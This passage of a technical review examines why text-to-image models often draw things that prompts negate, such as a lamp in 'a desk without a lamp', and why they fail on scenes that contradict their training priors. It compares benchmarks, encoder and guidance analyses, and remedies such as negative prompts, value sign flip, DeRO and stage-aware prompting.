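Accuracy for distance barely changed, from 45.8% for positive statements to 43.2% for negated ones, but this does not mean that the models understood "not near". The software classes every pair of objects as either near or far, and the benchmark uses the two words about equally often, so a model that ignored distance would be right about half the time in both cases. Where the software could evaluate the pair, negated distance statements passed 48% of the time (14,764 of 30,620), which is close to chance. Accuracy for depth rose slightly, from 41.7% to 44.0%, but 55.5% of the negated depth statements that passed did so only because the software could not tell which object was in front.

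In the whole experiment, 280,067 statements failed. In 41.5% of these failures, the picture showed the colour, material or relation that the prompt had forbidden, and for colour the share was 61%. Another 25.9% were positive statements that the picture did not satisfy. The rest involved too many objects, missing objects or unclear measurements. The benchmark has as many positive statements as negated ones, so models broke prohibitions more often than they failed to follow positive requests.

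The results also help test Vatsa and colleagues' claim that negation interferes with other requirements. Their ratio ρ falls below 1 when requirements interfere. For FLUX.2-dev, it is 0.86 for two positive statements and 0.70 for one positive and one negated. Across the eleven models, ρ for the mixed prompts ranges from about 0.6 to 1.0. These ratios are approximate, because they average over categories of different difficulty and the second statement adds an object. They suggest that "not" interferes somewhat in many models, but most of the decline in success still comes from multiplying the low success rates for each statement.

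Elfatairy and colleagues also replaced the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to handle negated captions, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Overall accuracy went from 14.5% to 14.9%, which is within the random variation of about 0.7 points either way, so there was no obvious improvement. The two versions also ran with different guidance strengths, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoder.

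### Comparing two pictures of the same scene

Another way to rule out accidental success is to check that the model can draw the unwanted thing when asked. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) pair each negated prompt, such as "a desk without a lamp", with a positive one that asks for the lamp. A language model wrote the 759,869 pairs in their benchmark, T2I-NSI. The benchmark covers explicit negation ("no streetlights"), negative prefixes and suffixes ("unlit") and words with a negative sense ("dirty" for "not clean"). They generated pictures for about 152,000 pairs with each of three open models, and for 228 to 1,200 pairs with each of three commercial ones. The open models and Midjourney used the same starting noise for both pictures in a pair.

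Three programs then estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the lamp is present in each picture. CLIP compares the picture with a phrase, InstructBLIP answers a question about it, and GroundingDINO tries to locate the object. All three receive only positive descriptions, which avoids asking them to interpret negation. The benchmark takes the median of their scores, calling it R⁺ for the positive prompt and R⁻ for the negated one. The negation sensitivity index is the difference:

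NSI = R⁺ − R⁻

If a lamp scores 0.9 in the first picture and 0.1 in the second, the index is 0.8. The index is 0 if the lamp scores 0.9 in both, but also if the model cannot draw lamps and the score is 0.1 in both. Gautam and colleagues therefore sort the pairs into six classes.

| Class | Score with positive prompt | Score with negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Success | at least 0.7 | at most 0.3 |
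| Partial suppression | at least 0.7 | between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Always present | at least 0.7 | at least 0.7 |
| Always absent | at most 0.3 | at most 0.3 |
| Inverse | at most 0.3 | at least 0.7 |
| Weakly rendered | any other pair with a score below 0.7 | |

The next table gives the index and the percentage of pairs in the main classes. Midjourney's results cover explicit negation only.

| Model | NSI | Success | Partial suppression | Always present | Weakly rendered |
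|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 0.038 | 0.29 | 12.09 | 15.50 | 71.81 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 0.06 | 12.54 | 13.03 | 74.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.020 | 0.03 | 9.16 | 16.92 | 73.59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 1.58 | 24.83 | 11.42 | 62.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 | 1.95 | 18.97 | 7.67 | 71.41 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.027 | 0.00 | 13.16 | 19.30 | 67.54 |

A different language model wrote the prompts for the commercial systems, so Gautam and colleagues also ran those prompts on the open models. GPT-Image-1.5 still scored about 3.5 times the open models' average, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image about 3.3 times. Midjourney was no better than the open models.

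All three open models did best with words such as "dirty", which name something to draw. FLUX.2-klein-9B scored 0.058 on these words and 0.027 on explicit "no" and "not". Negated relations, such as "not on the table", scored lowest of the five target types. The checking programs may partly explain these differences, since they recognise some kinds of content more reliably than others.

### What the index misses

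The index of 0.038 is so low in large part because of how the benchmark measures presence, so it overstates how much the models disregard negation. CLIP scores barely change when a model removes something. They mostly lie between 0.58 and 0.63, and on average they differ by no more than 0.004 between the positive and negated pictures. The detector's scores differ by at most 0.011 on average. Only the question-answering program's scores change much, by an average of 0.09 to 0.16.

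Taking the median hides much of that change. In an invented example, CLIP, the question-answering program and the detector give a lamp 0.61, 0.95 and 0.75 in the positive picture, so the median is 0.75. In the negated picture the lamp is gone, and the question-answering score falls to 0.05. If CLIP gives 0.60 and the detector 0.75, the median falls only to 0.60, for an index of 0.15. If CLIP stays near 0.6, a pair can count as a success only if both of the other programs detect the lamp in the first picture and its absence in the second.

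Nine annotators rated pictures by FLUX.2-klein-9B and Qwen-Image-2512, looking for the target without seeing the prompt. In a representative sample of 600 pairs, they rated 6.2% as full successes, while the software counted only 0.5%. But they still saw the target in 87.3% of the negated images. The software therefore underestimates successes, but correctly shows that these two models usually fail.

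The class labels are much less reliable than that overall conclusion. With the two intermediate classes merged, the software's labels matched the annotators' for 42% of pairs, and kappa was only 0.09. Much of the disagreement comes from pairs that the software placed in the intermediate classes but the annotators considered always present. Gautam and colleagues chose the 0.3 and 0.7 thresholds by hand, and the share of pairs in the intermediate classes ranged from 10% to 97% under other thresholds they tried. The annotators did not agree closely with one another either.

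Inverse pairs, in which a model draws the lamp only when told not to, were very rare. The software found five in more than 450,000 evaluations of the open models, and humans found three in 600. This is nearly inevitable because an inverse pair requires the model to fail a plain request for a lamp, and only about 0.6% of pairs scored below 0.3 with the positive prompt. By a looser criterion, 4.2% to 8.3% of pairs scored at least 0.1 higher with the negated prompt than with the positive one, though some of these differences could be noise.

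NegT2IBench gives a usable estimate of how often open models draw a colour, material or relation that the prompt rules out, when the objects themselves must still appear. It uses one English phrasing for each type of statement and does not test commercial models or prompts that ask for an object to be left out. T2I-NSI covers far more kinds of negation and includes commercial models. Its index is useful for ranking models on the same prompts, but should not be read as a success rate.

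Neither benchmark includes a control prompt that leaves out the forbidden thing, such as "a cup" to compare with "a non-red cup". Without one, they cannot show whether "non-red" leads to more red cups than not mentioning colour. Elfatairy and colleagues say such a control would fit their design, but leave it for future work.

### Results for commercial models

Commercial models do much better on simple prompts than the T2I-NSI index suggests. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on prompts with words such as "no", "without" and "never". GPT-Image-1.5, Ideogram v3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image drew the forbidden thing in at most 12% of their images. The five open models did so in 34% to 64%. Huang and colleagues also generated images from prompts with the forbidden thing's name blanked out, a control that the other two benchmarks lack.

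Claude Opus 5, a vision-language model, judged the pictures in this study, and it agreed fairly well with people (kappa 0.70) about whether a picture wrongly showed something the prompt had mentioned. The 12% figure is therefore better evidence about simple absences than the T2I-NSI classes, since Gautam and colleagues did not check their commercial results against human ratings. Huang and colleagues used templates that say something is absent from the scene, while T2I-NSI also includes negated attributes, relations and nested statements. Commercial systems could therefore be good at "no lamp" and still struggle with "not on the table". Both studies found that GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image handle negation better than the open models they tested.

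There is less evidence about newer systems. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested GPT-Image-2, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and two open models on simple scenes of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders. Some prompts included a negated rule, such as "No object is sphere", and human annotators recorded what each picture contained. The best model satisfied 84% of the prompts with one rule but only 20% of those with several. These figures pool negated and positive rules, so they do not show the success rate for negation alone. GenOlympiad, the set of very hard prompts by Hu and colleagues, was used to test GPT-Image-2.5, but none of its nine categories is negation. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* already recommends that users of GPT-Image-2 and 2.5 try version 2.6.

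A commercial system that obeys "no" may still draw things that a prompt mentions for other reasons. Huang and colleagues also wrote prompts that mention something in a comparison, in a character's thoughts or as out of the viewer's sight. For "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", Gemini put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Every system wrongly drew the mentioned thing in at least 32% of its images for each of the three kinds of prompt. When the thing should have been out of sight, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image drew it in 95% of its images. Ordinary users would see lower rates, because the researchers kept only prompts on which Gemini had already failed at least once.

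Expanding the prompt with a language model helped only partly, and mostly when the expanded prompt left out the word for the unwanted thing. Conwell and colleagues described the same pattern with DALL-E 3 two years earlier. GPT-Image-1.5, Ideogram and Gemini all rewrite prompts internally, so their good results with "no" may be due as much to the rewriting as to the image model.

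## Why negation gets lost and how it can be enforced

An image model given the prompt "a desk without a lamp" can lose the word "without" at several points. Very few of its training captions name absent things. Its text encoder then tends to give "no lamp" an embedding close to that of "lamp". Finally, guidance strengthens the prompt's effect on the picture, including any lamp the prompt introduced.

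### From caption to embedding

Negation words appear in under 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large training set of web images, and make up 0.08% of the words, according to Kulkarni's student poster *Generative Image Models do NOT “Know” how to interpret “No”*. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that training also did little to make CLIP sensitive to the few negation words in its captions, because a batch rarely contained both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass".

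With the desk prompt, any patch of the unfinished image that attends to "lamp" takes in information about lamps. The word "without" can only help by changing what the generator does with "lamp", because no part of a picture looks like "without".

### What NegBench found

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) measured how badly CLIP-type models handle negation. Their benchmark, NegBench, has 79,000 examples in 18 task variations, covering photographs, videos and medical images. For each picture, they listed things it shows and absent things that often accompany them. A language model then turned these lists into natural-sounding captions. In one task, the model being tested searches a collection for a description such as "a beach with no people", and succeeds if the right picture is among its first five results. In the other, it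 chooses among four captions that differ only in what they affirm or negate.

Adding a negated statement to searches of COCO, a standard photograph collection, lowered the success rate of three ordinary versions of CLIP by 6.8 to 7.7 percentage points. The drops were larger on a set of 10,000 pairs of generated images, in which only one picture in each pair contains a given object. Even ConCLIP, a version trained specifically on negation, lost 18 points on these pairs. On the four-caption task, most models did about as well as random guessing (25%), and the best scored 39%. Increasing the model size from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not help.

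On one photograph collection, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption was affirmative, but only 3% of the time when it was negative. Guessing would have done much better than 3%, so CLIP's mistakes were systematic. If a photograph shows a dog and no cat, "This image does not include a cat" is true. But "This image does not include a dog" contains a word that matches the picture, so a model that ignores "not" will choose the false caption. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most of the models often chose false denials of this kind.

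They also plotted the embeddings of affirmative and negated captions. In CLIP the two groups overlapped, while a text-only language model separated them clearly. ConCLIP separated them too, but put all the negated captions in nearly the same place, whatever they negated. Those embeddings might indicate to an image generator that something should be missing, but not what.

### A direction for negation

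A plot shows only the largest differences between embeddings, so overlap in a plot does not prove that the information is missing. To look for smaller differences, Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 COCO captions, had a language model write a negated version of each, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the originals from the negated versions using the vectors inside CLIP's text encoder. At the encoder's fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate on new captions for all three versions of CLIP they tried. It did worse at the last layers, so the signal seems to fade before the encoder produces its final embedding.

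The classifier's weights define a direction W in the space of these vectors. Sammani and colleagues then pushed the vector h of a negated search towards W:

h′ = (1 − α)h + α‖h‖ W/‖W‖

The factor ‖h‖, the length of h, keeps the new vector at about the right size. The best value of α was 0.13. In a test of 900 short searches, such as a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier, steering raised the share of correct top results from 44.9% to 54.3%. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples reached 53.1%, though two smaller judge models rated it slightly above the steered version. Steering therefore did about as well as fine-tuning but used only the 4,000 captions and their negated versions.

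CLIP's embedding space contains a usable but crude negation direction. The classifier could score 99% by detecting a negation word in a caption, without representing what the word applies to. Steering also adds the same direction whether the search excludes a cashier or a lamp. The experiments covered only image search, so they don't show that steering would remove a lamp from a generated picture.

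*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) offers a proof that a space like CLIP's cannot represent negation accurately. The embedding of "not x" should match pictures of x worse than pictures of anything else, and the vector that best achieves this points directly away from x. But this makes "not x" and "not y" exactly as similar to each other as x and y are, and the proof requires them to be more similar. The proof rules out a perfect representation, but not an approximate one that improves searches. *SpaceVLM* (2025) treats each concept as a region of the space instead of looking for a single point, so "no lamp" can mean anywhere outside the lamp region. That suits a search engine, which only has to reject pictures, but an image generator still needs something to draw.

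### How guidance strengthens the lamp

At each denoising step, guidance combines two predictions:

guided = base + w(prompted − base)

The base is usually the prediction made without a prompt, and w sets the strength. When w is 1, the result is the prompted prediction. Higher values push the picture further in the direction the prompt moved it.

Suppose a single number measured how strongly a prediction pushes the picture towards a lamp, with negative numbers pushing away from one. Real predictions contain many thousands of numbers, and the values here are invented. Without a prompt, the lamp signal is 0.2. The prompt "a desk without a lamp" raises it to 0.7, because the encoder's output captures "lamp" but little of "without". With w = 3, the guided signal is 0.2 + 3(0.7 − 0.2) = 1.7, so guidance more than doubles the mistaken push towards a lamp. If the prompt had lowered the signal to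 0.1, the guided signal would have been −0.1, which would have helped to keep the lamp out.

A negative prompt uses this arithmetic to remove things. The user types "a desk" in the main field and "lamp" in a separate one, and the prediction for "lamp" replaces the base:

guided = negative + w(prompted − negative)

If "lamp" gives a signal of 1.0 and "a desk" gives 0.4, since desks often have lamps, the result is 1.0 + 3(0.4 − 1.0) = −0.8, which moves the picture away from a lamp. The encoder doesn't have to process "without", because the user has already listed the unwanted thing separately and the formula subtracts it.

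Negative prompts still fail often. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) cites earlier work showing that they act with a delay, cancelling the unwanted object only once it has begun to appear. A negative prompt applied too early can even cause the object to appear, and the earlier researchers got better results by switching it on later. Negation is also harder when the unwanted thing is part of the wanted one, because pushing the image away from "wheels" may also push it away from "bicycle".

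Guo and Du tested such cases with 200 prompts, each paired with a negative prompt that usually names an essential part of the main object, such as the wheels of a bike. With Qwen-Image, the forbidden thing was absent from only 19% of the pictures when they used the negative prompt, and from 10% when they wrote the negation into the prompt itself.

### Models that draw in a few steps

Many fast image models cannot use ordinary negative prompts because they normally run without guidance. Developers distil these models, training them to reproduce in one to eight steps what a slower model does in dozens. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, explain why simply adding guidance back fails. The guidance formula assumes that its two predictions describe roughly the same scene. They stay aligned over many small steps, but a single step in a fast model can produce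 two quite different pictures, and subtracting one from the other leaves visual artifacts. Guo and Du tried adding guidance to a four-step model, asking for a Canadian winter landscape and putting "lake" in the negative prompt. The lake stayed, and the trees were badly oversaturated.

Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG) moves the subtraction inside the network. Let Z⁺ be the output of an attention layer for the main prompt and Z⁻ its output for the negative one. The method first computes

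Z̃ = Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻)

where φ is the strength. It then shrinks any part of Z̃ that has grown too large compared with Z⁺, and blends the result with Z⁺ so that later layers receive values close to those they saw in training. The method needs no retraining, but it adds between 12% and 87% to the time per step, depending on the model. Most of the evaluation used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", so it shows mainly that NAG improves image quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails to remove a concept completely and that very high strengths distort the picture.

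NAG applies the same strength across the whole image, while value sign flip, Guo and Du's method, adapts to each patch. It adds the tokens of the negative prompt to the ordinary attention calculation but reverses the sign of their values. A patch where a lamp is forming matches the key for "lamp" and gives it a high weight, so more of the lamp's value is subtracted there. If the weight is 50%, the patch receives −0.5 times the lamp's value, while a patch of bare wall with a weight of 2% receives only −0.02 times. The keys must keep their original sign, because when Guo and Du reversed the whole embedding, including the keys, the method had almost no effect, probably because the lamp-like patches no longer matched.

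The next table gives their results on the 200 pairs. A judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked whether each picture left out the forbidden thing and whether it still showed the main object, and rated the picture's quality. The first five rows are results from a fast model.

| Method | Forbidden thing absent (%) | Main object correct (%) | Quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 19.5 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
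| NAG | 22.0 | 99.3 | 96.8 |
| NAG, retuned for removal | 32.0 | 97.5 | 90.1 |
| Value sign flip, quality setting | 42.0 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Value sign flip, strong setting | 54.5 | 87.0 | 95.2 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28 steps | 30.0 | 100.0 | 95.6 |
| Draw first, then edit the object out | 48.8 | 87.5 | 95.8 |
| Nano Banana | 49.8 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 97.8 | 95.4 |

Value sign flip removes more of what the negative prompt names than ordinary guidance does in a much slower model, but its strong setting damages the main object in about one picture in eight. People who checked pictures for ten of the prompts found the forbidden thing absent from 55% of those made with value sign flip at its quality setting and 25% of those made with the retuned NAG. They checked only 20 pictures per method. When Kulkarni tried both methods on a wall clock with "minute hand" as the negative prompt,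 NAG left the minute hand in place and value sign flip drew several hands.

### Rewriting the negation as a description

A language model can remove the negation before the prompt reaches the encoder by rewriting "a desk without a lamp" as "a bare wooden desk with a closed notebook". Without a "lamp" token, attention has no lamp information to spread. DALL-E 3 did better when its rewrites replaced the unwanted word, and the open models that Gautam and colleagues tested also did better with words such as "dirty" than with an explicit "no" or "not".

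Rewriting the prompt works less well when the model tends to add the unwanted thing anyway. For example, models tend to put bread in a bakery whether or not the prompt mentions it. Some of Guo and Du's main prompts implied the absence with words like "empty", but without a negative prompt, only 19.5% of the pictures left out the forbidden thing. Kulkarni likewise found that rewording fixes basic errors but is largely ineffective when an object should lack one of its parts. "A clock with only an hour hand" describes the object without negation, but nearly every clock in the training data has at least two hands.

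A rewrite also narrows the request. If the language model tends to pick similar scenes, such as a desk with a notebook, the pictures will vary less than the prompt allows.

### Taking the bread out of the embedding

Park and colleagues, whose example is the bakery without bread, edit the embedding itself. In their method, DeRO, a language model first writes two sets of descriptions. The first describes scenes full of the unwanted thing, such as a bakery counter stacked with warm loaves. The second describes the wanted scene without negation, such as a bakery counter with neatly arranged empty racks. DeRO then uses singular value decomposition to find the main direction along which the embeddings in each set vary.

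Let x be the embedding of the original prompt. P_S projects an embedding onto the line for the bread-free descriptions, P_B projects it onto the line for the bread-filled ones, and I leaves it unchanged. The new embedding is

x̂ = (I − P_B)P_S x + P_S(I − P_B)x

The first term moves the prompt towards an empty bakery and then removes what resembles bread. The second reverses the order, which is meant to recover details of style that the first loses. The image model stays the same.

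On 480 prompts, DeRO raised the average score of FLUX.1 from 0.661 to 0.842 on an automatic measure based on questions about the picture. NAG reached 0.826. Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.460 to 0.595. The effect on FLUX.1 varied with the wording. Its score for "without" rose from 0.250 to 0.667, but its score for "missing" fell from 0.845 to 0.765, and NAG did better than DeRO on "no". In a study with 32 participants, DeRO received 54% of the preferences for how well the picture matched the prompt, and NAG received 35%.

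DeRO resembles prompt rewriting because most of the new embedding comes from what the language model wrote. In the published algorithm, each line passes through the average of one set of descriptions, and the original prompt only determines a position along the line. The method therefore depends on the quality of those descriptions, which Park and colleagues name as a limitation. Their main comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, giving the image model one of the bread-free descriptions as its prompt, so it is unclear how much the projections add.

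### Why a better encoder helps so little

Retraining the text encoder seems the most direct remedy, and it improves image search. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 30 million synthetic captions that mention absent objects. This raised its success rate on negated COCO searches from 48.0% to 57.8% and its accuracy on the four-caption task from 39.2% to 47.3%. However, fine-tuning on the original captions, with no added negation, raised the search figure to 54.5%, so about two thirds of that gain came from extra training in general. The four-caption gain did come from the negation, because fine-tuning on the original captions lowered that score to 34.7%. A further round of training data built for the four-caption task raised the score to 54.4% but made ordinary searches worse.

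Other teams have made the data easier to produce or the encoder easier to reuse. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) creates negated captions during training rather than beforehand. *Know "No" Better* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on 229,000 image-caption pairs while keeping the embedding space close to the original, so that other systems could use the new encoder, NegationCLIP, without adjustment. Yet putting NegationCLIP into Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9% on the benchmark by Elfatairy and colleagues, which includes both positive and negated prompts.

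The likely reason is that the generator was trained on the old encoder's vectors, with very few captions that mentioned anything absent. It therefore had little chance to learn that some difference in a vector means "leave this out". A new encoder can mark "no lamp" clearly, but the generator hasn't learned to respond to that mark and still receives a vector for "lamp". Elfatairy and colleagues also say that distinguishing "not red" from "red" helps only if the generator can act on the distinction. Sammani and colleagues' finding that ordinary CLIP already carries a negation signal fits this explanation too. The encoder swap is weak evidence by itself, because it involved one old model and the two versions ran at different guidance strengths.

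Like NegationCLIP, DeRO changes only the embedding, but its gains are much larger. NegationCLIP's embedding is meant to represent bread as negated, while DeRO's is meant to contain no bread at all. Frozen generators can evidently omit many of the negated items when the embedding describes the scene that should remain. The main fault therefore seems to lie between the encoder and the generator, since neither has learned to combine "bakery" and "without bread" into a bakery with no bread. Negative prompts and value sign flip subtract the negated content arithmetically, while prompt rewriting uses a language model to remove it.

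This account explains the desk example better than the clock example. Even directly steering the generator away from the minute hand did not produce a proper one-handed clock, so the generator's prior is probably a separate obstacle in that case. Elfatairy and colleagues expect that real improvement will require training image models on examples that contain negation. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a generator on captions that name absent things, one with the original encoder and one with NegationCLIP. If both improved equally, the original encoder was already good enough, and the generator hadn't learned to use its output.

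## Prompts that contradict the training data or themselves

Image models fail at many requests that an artist could easily draw, such as a clock with only an hour hand. Another example, from Huberman and colleagues, is a butterfly in a bee's hive, which models tend to place on a flower. A round square is a different problem because no picture of it would be correct, so researchers can only record what a model does instead.

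### How a familiar scene replaces an unusual one

In Huberman and colleagues' definition, concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model's prior links A to a third concept, C, that B contradicts. In the hive example, A is the butterfly, B is the hive and C is the flower a butterfly usually sits on, which the prompt never mentions. The definition depends on the model, so one trained on thousands of images of butterflies in hives would not have this contradiction.

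C can also be a mood or a style. Models associate Disneyland with happiness, which works against a prompt for someone crying there. FLUX.1 normally makes realistic pictures, but it often turned fantastical prompts, such as a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle, into cartoons, even when the prompt specified a photorealistic image. This is presumably because most pictures of such scenes are cartoons.

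Given the prompt "a woman writing with a dart", the model drew a pen. In its attention maps, "writing" and "dart" both influenced the area around the woman's hand, but "writing" had the higher weight. The two words compete for the same patches, much as two colours do when one leaks onto the wrong object.

The best-known example is a glass of wine filled to the brim. *i asked chatgpt for full glass of wine* (2025), a blog's copy of an article credited to Ben Patterson, reports that even a request for a "COMPLETELY full" glass tended to produce a half-full one. Liverpool Hope University's *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?* gives the usual explanation, that the models reproduce the wine level most common in their training pictures. Captions may add to the problem, because people often call a normal serving of wine "a full glass".

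Both accounts are anecdotes, and neither gives a success rate. A later post in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Can't ChatGPT* attributes the failure to DALL-E and reports that the next image model no longer had the problem. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis still offers the prompt as an informal test, *Full Glass of Wine*. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) more systematically examines prompts about the states of objects, such as a cup "filled to the brim with hot coffee". It shows commercial models failing on such prompts and recommends better captions in the training data.

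### Iced coke in a tea cup

Zhao, Deng and colleagues had already described the same three-part pattern in *Lost in Translation* (2024). They asked Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and SDXL (an open version of Stable Diffusion) for a tea cup of iced coke. All three drew a glass instead, because iced coke usually comes in one.

To find more cases, the researchers chose 50 troublesome pairs of concepts and had GPT-3.5 extend the list to 499, including drinks in the wrong container and animals in the wrong habitat. They generated 20 images for each pair and checked all 9,980 by hand. For 272 pairs, all 20 images were wrong. They judged that 173 of these pairs involved a hidden third concept and attributed the rest to more ordinary failures.

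Their remedy, Mixture of Concept Experts (MoCE), gives SDXL only the concept it tends to lose, such as the tea cup, during the first denoising steps, then switches to the full prompt. A program searches for the best moment to switch by comparing how well the picture matches each of the two concepts.

MoCE produced correct pictures for more than half of the 173 pairs, about as many as DALL-E 3. Attend-and-Excite, which makes sure that every named object gets attention somewhere, barely helped. However, the comparison with plain SDXL exaggerates the advantage of every other method, because Zhao and colleagues selected the pairs for SDXL's score of zero on them. A second batch of 20 images from SDXL would probably have included a few successes by chance.

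The automatic scores also reflected the association the researchers wanted to overcome. CLIPScore rated correct pictures of coke in a tea cup as worse matches for "iced coke" than pictures of coke in a glass. A program that uses such scores to choose the switching point may therefore steer partly towards the wrong picture.

### Changing the prompt as the picture forms

If the prompt omits a concept at first, the layout may leave little room for it. When Huberman and colleagues prompted FLUX.1 with only a desert and added a snowman at the fifth step, the snowman came out small. Their method, stage-aware prompting, starts with a stand-in for the concept instead. In one experiment, they used a dog and a bird as stand-ins for a wolf and a bat.

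GPT-4o, a language model, plans the stand-ins before the image model starts. Its instructions include 20 worked examples and a rough timetable for a run of 50 steps. The layout and main colours form in steps 0 to 2, shapes and poses in steps 3 to 6, identities and materials in steps 7 to 10, and finer details after that. GPT-4o first writes a sentence explaining what clashes in the prompt. It then writes up to three prompts, ending with the original, and chooses when to switch between them. If nothing clashes, it returns the original prompt unchanged.

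For "a lion is doing a handstand", the problem is that lions in photographs stand on four legs or lie down. GPT-4o produced this plan:

| Steps | Scene in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | A man is doing a handstand in the park |
| 5–6 | The same handstand, with the man in a lion costume |
| 7–50 | A lion is doing a handstand in the park |

The man gives the image an upside-down body with its weight on its hands. The costume then adds a lion's colour and outline without changing the pose. By step 7 the pose is hard to change, so the model can only match the word "lion" by drawing a lion in that position. The first six steps therefore determine whether the picture succeeds, even though the real subject guides the other 44 of the 50.

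A good stand-in has the right shape and behaviour but none of the unwanted associations. GPT-4o started with a leaf for a coin floating on water. It used white smoke for a dragon blowing water and a blue ogre for a blue Shrek.

Huberman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of prompts. Whoops! has 500 prompts that defy common sense, and Whoops-Hard is a subset of 100 difficult ones. ContraBench has 40 new prompts that ChatGPT proposed and people filtered, such as "a cruise ship parked in a bathtub". GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well each image matched its prompt, and the researchers multiplied the average by 20, so scores range from 20 to 100.

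| Method | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev, stage-aware prompting | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, stage-aware prompting | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |
| R2F | 83.5 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| VL-DNP | 82.8 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Annealing Guidance | 79.6 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| ELLA | 69.1 | 45.2 | 55.2 |

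The last four rows show earlier methods. R2F alternates between rare and common descriptions during generation, and it often produced hybrids of the two concepts. VL-DNP uses a vision-language model to choose negative prompts, Annealing Guidance adjusts the guidance strength at each step, and ELLA is a fine-tuned version of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Stage-aware prompting helped both image models but did not solve the problem. A score of 60 corresponds to 3 out of 5, which the judge's instructions define as a picture in which the main subjects are present but important attributes or actions are missing or wrong. GPT-4o both planned the prompts and judged the results, so its scores could have been biased towards its own interpretations.

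In a more independent check, 61 participants each compared 24 pairs of images. They preferred stage-aware prompting for accuracy in 81% of the comparisons with plain FLUX.1 and 70% of those with Stable Diffusion 3. For visual quality, the figures were 63% and 72%. The study included no commercial system, so it doesn't show whether the newest products still need stage-aware prompting.

Much of the improvement comes from the language model's knowledge of which things usually go together. Removing the worked examples from its instructions lowered FLUX.1's score on Whoops-Hard from 62.1 to 48.0. When GPT-4o no longer had to explain the clash, the score fell to 46.5, close to the 44.3 of plain FLUX.1. The exact timing of the switches mattered less. Moving them by up to one step had almost no effect, and moving them by up to two steps lowered the score to 58.5.

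The researchers blamed 63.3% of the remaining failures on a poor choice of stand-in, and correcting it by hand often fixed the picture. They attributed another 33.3% to FLUX.1 itself, which could not draw an empty swimming pool or a compass marked north, south, south and west, even with the right sequence of prompts. In many other cases, the model could already draw the unusual scene, but its usual first steps led to a different picture.

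### Replacing objects one at a time

*Replace in Translation* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) also starts from an ordinary scene, but generates a whole picture of it before changing anything. For "a cat astronaut riding a horse on the moon", the language model DeepSeek-R1 begins with a man riding a horse on grassland. It then plans one edit that changes the man into a human astronaut and the grassland into the moon, and a second that changes the human into a cat. ControlNet, a system that uses one picture to control the layout of the next, carries out the edits.

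After each edit, a program checks the picture against questions such as whether it contains the required objects. If fewer than 60% of the answers are positive, the system returns to the previous picture and tries again. Stage-aware prompting has no such check, but it needs only one run of the image model and one call to the language model.

Li, Tao and colleagues tested prompts that combine two, three or five things that rarely appear together. They measured the share of the required things that each image contained. The table gives the averages in percent.

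| Method | Two things | Three things | Five things |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 80 | 64 | 12 |
| MoCE | 86 | 72 | 32 |
| DALL-E 3 | 85 | 76 | 36 |
| SANA-1.6B | 86 | 82 | 41 |
| Stepwise replacement | 91 | 84 | 45 |

The advantage over SANA-1.6B, a small model that draws the scene in one go, is only two to five points. The paper also gives two different figures for stepwise replacement on a mixed set of prompts, 62% in a table and 80% in the text.

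This measure also checks only whether the objects are present, not how they fit together, which is much of what makes the prompts difficult. For "a bird inside a sneaker", a picture of the bird standing next to the shoe would get full marks. So would a glass of coke beside an empty tea cup when the prompt asked for coke in the cup. The results therefore show that fewer objects disappear when a system adds them gradually, but they are weak evidence that the system overcomes the prior for how objects usually combine. Nobody appears to have compared this method with stage-aware prompting on the same prompts.

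### Requests that no picture can satisfy

If a cup must be wholly red and wholly blue, neither a better stand-in nor a slower series of edits can produce a correct picture. A system can respond in at least seven ways:

| Response | A cup wholly red and wholly blue | A round square |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one attribute | A red cup | A circle |
| Blend the attributes | A purple cup | A square with rounded corners |
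| Split the object | A cup with a red half and a blue half | A shape with one curved side and three straight ones |
| Show two objects | A red cup beside a blue one | A circle beside a square |
| Use an ambiguous form | A cup whose glaze changes colour with the viewing angle | A cylinder that looks round from above and square from the side |
| Add a label | A red cup with "blue" written on it | A circle with the caption "round square" |
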